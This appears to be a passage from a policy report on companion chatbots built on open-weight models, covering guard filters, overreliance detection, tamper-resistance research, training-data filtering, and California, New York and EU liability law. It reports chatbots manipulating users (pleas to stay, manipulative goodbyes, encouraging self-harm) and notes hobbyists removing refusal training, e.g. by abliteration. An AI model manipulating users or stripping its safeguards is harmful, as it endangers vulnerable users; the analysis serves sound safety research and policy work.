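Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced inappropriate content by 50% to 79%, depending on the chatbot. This counts every flagged reply as prevented, but no real user saw the warnings. A user in love with a character might ignore or resent a warning below its message. Each test conversation also had only one exchange, so SHIELD detected replies that might encourage attachment rather than attachment itself. *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) proposes a similar supervisor that checks a conversation as it continues, but its dataset contained only thirty synthetic dialogues.

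### Looking for dependence in users' messages

A filter that reads only the chatbot's replies can miss a user who is becoming dependent on the chatbot's kindness. *From Reliance to Overreliance* therefore examines users' behaviour in 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. The researchers labelled 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63% of conversations, and visible harm linked to the chatbot appeared in 10.5%.

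Three open models met the researchers' standard for detecting 12 of the 14 behaviours. The researchers ran these models on their own hardware to avoid sending intimate messages to an outside company. A builder could do the same, so open weights can make monitoring more private.

The two behaviours the models missed were returning compulsively and saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people. Both are among the behaviours closest to dependence, but the data contained only one example of the first and five of the second, too few for a useful test. The researchers had also removed conversations that were purely role-play, a major use of companion products.

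Detection would be harder in a working product because most messages show no sign of a problem. In the tests, one message in five showed the target behaviour, but emotional dependence on the chatbot appeared in only 178 of all 12,726 user messages. If a detector caught 80% of such messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 80% of its flags would be correct at the test's proportions. Across all 12,726 messages, it would produce about 142 correct flags and 627 false ones, so only 18% would be correct.

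Counting flags for each user over several weeks would help, since random errors are less likely to cluster in one account. The paper recommends this kind of approach, with stronger interventions as patterns recur and combine. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed signs of overreliance. But the study tested only detection, so it doesn't show whether a reminder or a limit would help the users in those conversations.

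### What a filter would cost a small builder

Training a guard is cheap once someone has made the examples. CompanionGuard took about 30 minutes to train on eight high-end processors, which would cost about $16 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour.

Running the guard costs more. In an app with 1,000 daily users who each receive 50 replies, a guard that reads 3,000 tokens per check, including its rules, would read 150 million tokens a day. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, the builder would pay $15 a day, or $450 a month. That is 45 cents per user, but if just 0.7% of users subscribe, as at Character.AI, and pay $10 a month, the app earns $70 a month. A guard as large as the chat model could nearly double what the builder already pays for the chatbot's replies, since both models read much of the same text. A much smaller guard would add little.

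The main expense is human review. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,500 mistaken flags a day in this app, and checking them at 30 seconds each would take a person 21 hours. A small builder would have to automate the response, perhaps by asking the chatbot for another draft whenever the guard flags one. That would make most false alarms harmless, though users would wait longer for some replies.

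Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that a noticeable delay could lead people to turn such a system off. They also expect many companion companies to resist adding the system, because their business depends on engagement. A filter that blocks a chatbot's pleas to stay might shorten conversations that companies want to lengthen.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A builder who doesn't want a filter can leave it out, so researchers have tried to make safeguards inside the weights harder to remove. Some methods simulate an attacker's further training and adjust the model to make that training less effective. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests so that it can't easily produce a useful answer.

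In TamperBench, their test of resistance to tampering, Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models and also tested five models that other researchers had already defended. None withstood full-strength tampering while remaining useful. The closest reduced the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but before any attack the defended model scored only 18% on a difficult exam, compared with about 45% for the original. Hossain said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences "don't yet appear strong enough" to guarantee that a released model stays safe.

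The defences worked better against accidental damage, which may matter more to a well-meaning companion builder. After further training on harmless text, one defended Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence. After a short training run in which 2% of the examples were harmful, a Qwen model scored 0.07 with another defence and 0.56 without it. The same defence helped a Llama model much less, reducing its score from 0.56 to 0.41.

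These defences protect a model's refusal of harmful requests. Even a perfect defence would not stop a builder from making the model more affectionate, because refusal training does not cover affection.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They searched every document for terms on a blocklist. In the strictest version, they removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of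 the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did poorly on questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This weakness lasted through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the main training run could withstand. An attacker with enough good data could train the models further, but assembling such data takes expertise. The research collection behind these tests and its related question sets cost more than $200,000 to make.

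Filtering has limits even for this purpose. The models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied information.

By the time O'Brien and colleagues published their results, several leading developers had also mentioned filtering their training data but gave few details about what they removed. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective, and another that found the effects of filtering did not last for narrow scientific topics.

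Filtering training data lasts best when it removes a whole field of science. Detailed knowledge of a pathogen, for example, comes from a small number of specialised documents. Affection and flattery can't be separated out in this way, because novels, letters, film scripts and forum posts all contain people who comfort, praise, miss or cling to one another. A developer who removed every such passage would have little ordinary conversation left to train on, and the resulting model would probably make a poor customer-service assistant as well as a poor companion.

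The behaviour would also be easy to teach again. In the study of warm models described earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues made several models noticeably warmer with only 1,617 rewritten conversations. A builder may not even need training conversations, since a persona prompt describing a jealous, adoring partner supplies the missing information.

Filtering training data might even backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into harmful replies, possibly because a model must recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to general tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance, but not to precise scientific facts. If they are right, a model trained on no text about emotional blackmail might be less able to avoid using it.

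### Hosts, app stores and payment companies

Other companies can act without the builder's consent. A hosting site can delete an uncensored model, although copies often remain elsewhere. A company that runs the model for a fee has more power because it can filter messages or close the builder's account.

App stores can remove a finished chatbot app. In 2025, Apple's rules banned apps with overtly sexual material, including written descriptions. Google Play banned AI apps intended mainly for sexual gratification and required apps that generate content to let users report offensive output. These rules apply whether a chatbot runs on an open or a closed model, but they cover its output and not users' attachment to it. Replika and Character.AI were available in app stores when De Freitas and colleagues found that the apps often responded manipulatively to users saying goodbye.

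A builder can also avoid the stores by running a website, as the 52 uncensored services traced by Lin and colleagues did. Such a service still needs a way to collect money, and since 2021 Mastercard has required sellers of adult content to verify the age and identity of the people shown and to review material before publication. Those rules, which suit photographs and videos of real people, are hard to apply to a chatbot because its characters aren't real and it writes each message on demand.

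Payment companies can still get AI services to change their rules by threatening to cut off card payments. Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, tightened its rules on sexual content in April 2025 to satisfy them. Its card processor stopped serving it the following month anyway, but the site stayed online. Civitai deals mainly in images, so the case is only indirect evidence about companion chatbots. Amazon's removal of many AI toys in December 2026 is more relevant, but too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on children.

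### Which remedies need a willing builder

Guard models, supervisors such as SHIELD, and checks for patterns in a user's messages are the only remedies described here that look for manipulation or dependence directly. Unless a law requires them, they depend on a builder being willing to install them, pay for them and accept some lost engagement. On a self-hosted chatbot, the user has to make that choice.

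Developers can filter training data to keep some specialised knowledge out of a model, and they can train models to resist tampering, which may reduce accidental damage. They can do both without any builder's help, but neither prevents a builder from making a companion chatbot that acts needy or flatters users.

Hosts, app stores and payment companies can act against a builder who is unwilling to add safeguards but needs their services. They could require a tested guard model or limits on manipulative farewells, although the store and card rules described above require neither. They have almost no power over someone who has already downloaded a model and uses it at home.

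## Who the law holds responsible for a chatbot built on someone else's model

The company that offers a companion chatbot to the public is usually legally responsible for it, whether or not it trained the model. California, New York and the European Union place most of their duties on that company. A developer that gives away a model's weights has few duties towards the users of other people's chatbots, and companion chatbot laws barely apply to self-hosting.

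A hypothetical example shows how the rules apply. A developer releases a model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. A hobbyist removes the refusal training and posts the altered model on Hugging Face. A five-person company abroad downloads it, adds a romantic persona and sells subscriptions to a companion app. A 15-year-old boy uses the app every night for months and hurts himself after the chatbot encourages him to.

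### The companion laws of California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some voice assistants.

New York's 2025 law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system that simulates a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A companion with no memory might fall outside this definition.

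California and New York both passed stricter laws on chatbots and minors in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on September 10. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law commemorates Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051-B on October 28.

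| Law | In force | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Tell users the chatbot is AI if they could reasonably think it human; have a suicide protocol; for known minors, give break reminders every three hours and guard against sexual material | Injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's 2025 law | November 2025 | Have a suicide protocol; tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human | Attorney general |
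| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child; assess and reduce risks to children; limit their time | Public prosecutors, for up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can sue for actual damages |
| New York S9051-B | January 2027 | Withhold 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature from minors and from anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | Attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |

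California and New York require similar suicide protocols. California's must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such thoughts and a similar referral. Penalties under New York's 2025 law go to a suicide prevention fund, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

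The 2026 laws also address attachment. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging the child from taking breaks. The default settings, which only a parent can change, limit a child's use of companion chatbots to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and long-term memory. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans many of the same behaviours, including flattery and claims to have human emotions. It also forbids using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier.

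These rules would cover much of what happened to the boy in the example, including the months of affection. But an operator breaks none of the four laws by letting an adult stay up with a loving chatbot until 2 a.m. every night, as long as it gives the required notices, has a suicide protocol and has checked the user's age.

California's chatbot safeguards specific to minors may also lapse for six months. SB 1119 removes SB 243's duties towards known minors but sets no start date for the removal, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most of the state's new laws. The replacement safeguards begin on July 1. The suicide protocol for all users stays in force throughout.

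### Who counts as an operator

Under SB 243, an operator is anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available" to a user in California. New York's laws cover anyone who provides a companion to a user in the state. The app company in the example is an operator under these definitions, even though it is based abroad and didn't train the model. It would also be an operator if it rented a closed model, so its duties don't depend on whether the weights are open.

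The developer is probably not an operator, because it released model weights and the laws cover chatbots or systems that people can talk to. If the developer also ran a public chat page for the same model, it would have an operator's duties for that page, but not for the foreign company's app. The hobbyist is in a similar position, and neither state's companion chatbot laws forbid removing a model's refusal training.

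Hugging Face, which hosts the altered weights, also offers a download rather than a conversation. A hosting company that runs models and lets visitors chat with them in a browser is much closer to the definition of an operator. A company that runs the model only for the app's builder is harder to classify, since the builder, not the hosting company, offers the companion to users.

If the boy downloads the model and runs it on his own computer, there is no other operator to hold responsible. New York's 2026 law excludes from its protected users anyone "acting as an operator", which may describe him. If his father had set up the chatbot for him, the father would seem to meet the law's definition of an operator, which includes individuals and has no exception for families, though the attorney general seems very unlikely to sue him.

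Legal responsibility doesn't guarantee payment. In California the boy's family could sue the foreign company under SB 243 if its lack of a suicide protocol led to his injury. In New York only the attorney general could enforce the companion laws. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the 2026 law gives users no right to sue, although an earlier version of the bill did. A judgment against a small company with no American assets may be worth little, in which case an app store or payment company could put more pressure on it than a court could.

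### Other states and Congress

State legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. These figures come from *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology. Several states, including Colorado, Georgia, Oregon and Washington, modelled their proposals on California's SB 243. Most proposals require regular notices that the chatbot isn't human, a crisis protocol and extra protection for minors, and leave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

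JCOTS recommends that Virginia define the responsible parties to include both developers and "deployers", those who put a model into use. That could cover more parties than the word "operator", but it would depend heavily on the rest of the definition. One Virginia bill covered developers, but only if they made a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. Another would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. It applied only to services with at least 500,000 monthly users, so it would not have covered the company in the example. Neither bill passed in 2026.

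The best-known federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification. As introduced in Congress, it covered anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to people in the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee's amended version covers people who make one publicly available. In both versions, "chatbot" includes a software application as well as an online service, so someone who offered a complete companion program for download might be covered. The state laws do not clearly reach that far. Model weights alone are not an application, so a developer who released only the weights would still have a good defence.

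The committee had approved the GUARD Act, but it had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed a wider package on children's online safety in June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package*, 2026). The package would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take breaks. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, and some senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-November senators still hoped to add online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

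### Garcia v. Character Technologies

People harmed by a chatbot can also use product liability, an older area of law that lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product and sometimes the maker of a part. The leading case on companion chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google.

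In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway held that the Character.AI app could be a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of an effective age check, rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

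The claim against Google matters most for a chatbot built on someone else's model. Character.AI's founders worked on language models at Google before leaving to start the company. Garcia alleged that the app grew out of Google's technology and that Google supplied computing services and other support. Google replied that it had not designed or run the app. Conway ruled that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it "substantially participated" in integrating its models into Character.AI.

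Garcia and families who had brought similar cases in other states agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026. The parties did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges can find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### What the component theory means for free weights

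American courts generally hold a component maker liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a finished product in a way that made the product defective. A company that makes a sound, general-purpose part isn't usually liable just because a customer used it badly.

Garcia's claim against Google succeeded at the first stage because of Google's alleged involvement. The developer in the example has never heard of the app, so it has no such involvement. Neither did EleutherAI, whose GPT-J model Chai used for the app linked to the Belgian man's death. A developer that helped a companion company train its model or design its app's memory would be much more exposed to liability. This theory gives developers some reason to avoid involvement with builders, which could also discourage them from giving useful safety advice.

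The boy's family could argue instead that the weights were defective from the start. Developers know that people remove refusal training, and a manufacturer is sometimes liable when a change it could have foreseen makes its product dangerous. The developer would answer that the model refused such requests when it was released, and that the hobbyist deliberately disabled this protection.

Many states also require the injured person to show that a reasonable safer design existed, which would be difficult here. When Hossain and colleagues tested defences against tampering, none both withstood a full-strength attack and left the model useful. The family might have to argue that the safer design was a closed model, and therefore that the developer should not have released the weights. A court might be reluctant to decide that in a case about one app.

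The developer's position would be weaker if the company had used the weights unaltered and the model had readily encouraged self-harm. The harmful behaviour would then have been in the component when the developer released it. The Apache licence's warranty disclaimer would not settle the matter, because the boy never agreed to it.

Product liability law applies mainly to businesses, so the hobbyist who gave away an altered model would probably face a negligence claim instead. The family would have to show that the hobbyist owed the boy a duty of care and that removing the safeguards led to his injury. Hugging Face could invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most liability for what others post. The app company is still the easiest defendant to blame, but it may be harder to find than the others.

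### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build with them. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give information to those who build on their models. It exempts models from these duties if they have a free and open-source licence and their weights and basic information about them are public. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also assess and reduce serious dangers.

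Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it without charge, and doesn't restrict services above a certain number of users. The Apache 2.0 licence meets these conditions, so the developer in the example has only the copyright and training-data duties unless its model poses systemic risk.

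Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model can also become its provider, with a developer's duties for the changes. This usually requires using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Few companion builders come close. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a builder would have to train the whole model on roughly 5 trillion more. The 1,617 conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues used to make models warmer would total about 1.6 million tokens, assuming 1,000 each, which is about three million times too few. The test measures the size of a change rather than its danger, so a hobbyist can remove a model's refusals by abliteration, which also takes very little computing power, and stay far below the threshold.

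The app company is still the provider of an AI *system*, because it puts a finished chatbot on the market under its own name. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required it to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A notice that a chatbot girlfriend is artificial would satisfy this duty but do little for a user who already knows and is attached anyway.

Article 5 has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Another has the same harm requirement but covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic situation. The second ban fits the 15-year-old's case better, because a regulator would not need to identify a deceptive technique.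 Many designs that build attachment would fall outside both bans. For example, a chatbot that begs its user to stay for another minute is manipulative, but it would be hard to show that staying caused significant harm.

The Act's open-source exemption doesn't protect a finished chatbot from Articles 5 and 50. But someone who runs a chatbot purely for personal use has no duties under the Act as its user, so the rules barely affect self-hosting.

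Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of these limits and small companies the lower. If the app company had a turnover of €500,000, its maximum fine would be €35,000. That could hurt a firm of five people, but it would not compensate the boy, who would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

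The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It states that software is a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive it replaces. It covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

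The boy could therefore claim against the app company for his injury. He could claim for dependence only if it amounted to a recognised psychological condition. He could also sue the company's importer or authorised representative in the EU, though an app sold only over the internet may have neither. If the app was on the market before December 9, the older rules would apply, at least until a substantial update.

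The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects hobbyists. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so the app company can't defend itself by blaming the altered model.

The exception less clearly protects the developer. Many developers are large companies that release free weights to attract customers, recruit researchers or weaken a competitor. The directive treats software as commercial if people give money or allow certain uses of their personal data in exchange for it, but it doesn't specifically address free weights that serve a business strategy. Even if a court called the release commercial, the developer could argue that the defect arose later, when the hobbyist removed the refusal training.

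### Regulators' actions against companion apps

Italy acted against a companion app before any of these laws existed. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of any real age check. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for processing the data, had not explained its practices properly and had not checked users' ages, even though it claimed to exclude minors. The authority also found that the age checks Luka had since added were inadequate.

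The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It didn't need to prove that Replika had made anyone dependent or to know who had trained the model. It could bring a similar case against the company in the example, which handles a child's intimate messages, but not against the model's developer, which never receives them. The regulation also exempts purely personal use at home.

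American regulators have also mostly relied on general law. JCOTS lists a Kentucky lawsuit from January 2026 that accuses Character.AI of addicting minors through its design, and a Pennsylvania lawsuit from May over a character that claimed to be a doctor of psychiatry. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

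All of these cases concern well-known companies. Focusing on them makes sense if regulators want to protect as many users as possible, but it leaves the law largely untested against small services like those that Lin and colleagues traced. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows another limit, since a regulator can win a penalty against a bankrupt company and still have to wait with its other creditors for the money.

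### Objections and replies

The most common objection is to age checks. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of New York's 2026 law defined a minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, yet effectively required operators to check every user's age. The final law has the same structure. An adult who wants a chatbot that remembers past conversations will have to prove their age. If a companion chatbot company kept that proof with the user's messages, a breach like Muah.AI's could expose both.

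New York's law partly addresses this concern. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions, and offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator. California lets operators use an age range supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. They can also skip the check and treat everyone as a child, though this wouldn't work for an app that sells romance. A company could still secretly keep the data under any law, and some teenagers will get round any check, perhaps by running a model themselves.

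Other critics object to how much the laws cover. The digital rights group EFF argued that the GUARD Act's original definitions could include search summaries and customer-service tools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warned that companies may not know whether SB 243 applies to their general-purpose chatbots. But a law limited to products sold as companions would miss general assistants, which people also form attachments to, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products.

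The objection about free speech is harder to answer. The First Amendment may protect a chatbot's output, and it also protects people's right to receive speech. New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions restrict what a chatbot may express, and courts usually examine such restrictions strictly. Supporters can reply that the law regulates the design of a product for children and leaves adults free to use it after an age check. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites, but that case concerned sexual material that states may already keep from minors, which does not include flattery. Time limits and break reminders are probably easier to defend than bans on particular kinds of statements.

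Compliance can also be expensive for a small builder. The app with 1,000 daily users in the previous section earned about $70 a month. At an assumed 50 cents per age check, checking those users once would cost $500, or about seven months' income. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that different rules in each state would complicate compliance without necessarily protecting children, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

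In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Common Sense Media that voluntary commitments would not solve the problem. The test results in earlier sections support that view for at least some companies. Lawmakers can reduce the cost of compliance in other ways. California's SB 1119 exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032, but not from its safety duties. That is a better compromise than exempting small operators altogether, because a five-person company can harm a teenager as badly as a large one.

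## The case for and against restricting the release of weights

Companion chatbot laws place their duties on whoever offers a chatbot to the public, so they barely reach someone who runs an uncensored model at home. Restricting the release of weights could reach that person, because it would take effect before there was a file to download. The argument for restriction has four premises:

1. Released weights make unmoderated chatbots possible.
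2. Those chatbots cause harm that would not otherwise occur.
3. Restricting release would reduce that harm.
4. The reduction would outweigh what people lose.

Released weights make some unmoderated chatbots possible, but nobody has measured how much harm this adds. Restricting releases now would probably prevent little of that harm, because small models that anyone can already download are good enough for companionship.

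### Which chatbots depend on released weights

A self-hosted companion requires downloadable weights. Most of the uncensored web services whose models Lin and colleagues could identify also ran on open models.

A company can build a harmful AI companion without open weights. Character.AI still ran its own closed model when Sewell Setzer, one of its users, died, and the teddy bear Kumma explained sexual fetishes while running on GPT-4o, which is also closed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* against assuming that closed release is safe, since the safeguards on closed models also fail.

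Supporters of restriction can reply that the developer of a closed model can at least intervene. OpenAI could set conditions on Jason Rohrer's companion service, but EleutherAI had no such power over Chai. Self-hosted companions need open weights, and services that advertise having no limits find them convenient, but an ordinary companion app could be just as badly moderated if it used a closed model.

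### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of open models is the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models or older technology. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is easy to find online.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing this risk. The table applies these steps to two harms from companion chatbots that were not among the seven kinds of misuse they surveyed.

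| Step | Replies that encourage suicide | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A careless builder or a self-hosting user runs a model that goes along with suicidal talk | A user comes to rely on a kind chatbot that is always available |
| Existing risk without open models | Closed chatbots sometimes fail in this way too | Closed companions also encourage attachment |
| Existing defences | Refusal training, filters, crisis referrals | Break reminders and time limits, mostly for minors |
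| Evidence of marginal risk | Uncensored models answer 69% to 80% of harmful test requests, and ordinary open models about 20% | No study compares users of open and closed companions |
| Ease of defending against it | Moderate in an app, hard on a home computer | Hard in an app, harder still on a home computer |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How many people self-host, and what they would use instead | The same, and whether filters affect attachment at all |

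The marginal-risk framework needs some adjustment to fit companion chatbots. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so an analyst begins by identifying the malicious actors and their resources. But users can become dependent on a chatbot without any malicious actor being involved. The builder may only want a popular product, and a user who self-hosts the model is both the person who removes the safeguards and the person at risk. A policy that prevents an adult from risking his own wellbeing requires a different justification from one that stops him from hurting someone else.

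Kapoor and colleagues examined two examples in detail. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people with no special skill make such images, and users could easily get around the models' safeguards.

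Role-play about child sexual abuse resembles the second example, because a closed model's developer would try to block it and an uncensored model would not. Dependence is closer to the first, since people can already become attached to closed companions whose filters allow affection. Judging "unmoderated companions" as a single category would miss this difference.

An invented example shows how marginal risk can be much smaller than total risk. Suppose 1,000 people use unmoderated companions and 2% of them, or 20 people, come to serious harm within a year. Among similar people, the rate is 1.5% for users of moderated companions and 0.5% for people who use none. Suppose also that after a restriction on new releases, 800 of the 1,000 keep using models they could already download, 150 move to moderated apps and 50 stop. The expected number harmed would fall from 20 to 18.5 (16 + 2.25 + 0.25),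 so the restriction would prevent 1.5 cases.

The effect of restricting weights depends on how much safer moderated companions are and how many people would switch to them. Nobody knows either number, but that doesn't show that the marginal risk is zero. When Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete, but stressed that this did not make the studies wrong. The same caution applies to companions, which researchers have hardly begun to study.

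### Whether restriction comes too late

The most practical objection to restricting releases is that the models that companion chatbots need are already public. Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights released in 2021. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored models in its collection had between three and eight billion weights, a size that many laptops can run. Builders also don't seem to seek out the newest models. The Dolphin family powers 30% of the GitHub applications in the collection, mainly because a popular free program offers it by default.

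Supporters of restriction can reply that future models will be more persuasive and have better memory and more natural voices. If so, withholding their weights would keep unmoderated companions from becoming more compelling.

A companion chatbot's memory depends partly on how much text its model can read at once. If a user and a companion exchange 100 messages a day, averaging 50 tokens each, they produce 5,000 tokens a day. A model that can read 32,000 tokens can therefore read about six days of conversation, and one that can read a million can read 200 days. A builder can also write a program that saves notes, such as the date of a sister's wedding, and adds the relevant ones to the start of each conversation. Restricting the release of weights would not affect that program, but newer models may use the notes more reliably, so a restriction would slow improvements in memory without stopping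 them.

Concern about voice is an even weaker reason to withhold language models' weights. Builders can add speech with separate models, and some of these, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, are already open. In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, an engaging voice also had no significant effect on emotional dependence.

The concern about persuasion is harder to dismiss. A more capable model might work out what keeps a particular person talking, and Rohrer's chatbot Samantha became less convincing when it had to run on weaker models. But people don't seem to need a very capable model to become attached, judging by Kirk and colleagues' trial with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

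A restriction could still reduce harm gradually. If closed companions kept improving while open ones did not, more people would move to closed ones, where a company could at least moderate the conversations. If only 500 people in the invented example kept their old models, while 400 moved to moderated apps and 100 stopped, the restriction would prevent 3.5 cases of harm instead of 1.5. This benefit would take years and would depend on closed companies moderating well, which many companion companies have not done so far.

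The objection that restriction is too late can lead regulators to overlook cumulative risk. If they compare each new model only with those already released, each release may seem to add almost nothing, even if ten together make a large difference. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, counted only risks beyond those of models already released. But it added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

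NTIA's other conditions would exclude many companions. A risk had to be greater than those from closed models, other technology, and models with fewer than 10 billion weights. A companion built on Chen-9B would fall below the size limit. NTIA acknowledged the problem with this limit, noting that people were already making sexual images of children with far smaller models.

A national restriction would also not stop foreign releases. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) states that most of the capable open models are Chinese. American law could forbid American companies to use or host them, but that would do little about copies on home computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. It is hard to see where one would be for a companion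 chatbot small enough to run on a laptop.

### What people would lose

Privacy is probably the most important benefit of open weights for companion users. A person who runs a model at home can discuss an affair, an illness or a sexual fantasy without sending the conversation to a company. The Muah.AI breach, which linked sexual requests to users' email addresses, shows the risk of a company holding such conversations. But users get this privacy only if they host the model themselves, and then nobody else can warn or protect them.

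Restricting the release of weights would also hinder outside research. Kirk and colleagues needed access to the weights to adjust a model's friendliness directly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments. They also describe researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate toxic online behaviour.

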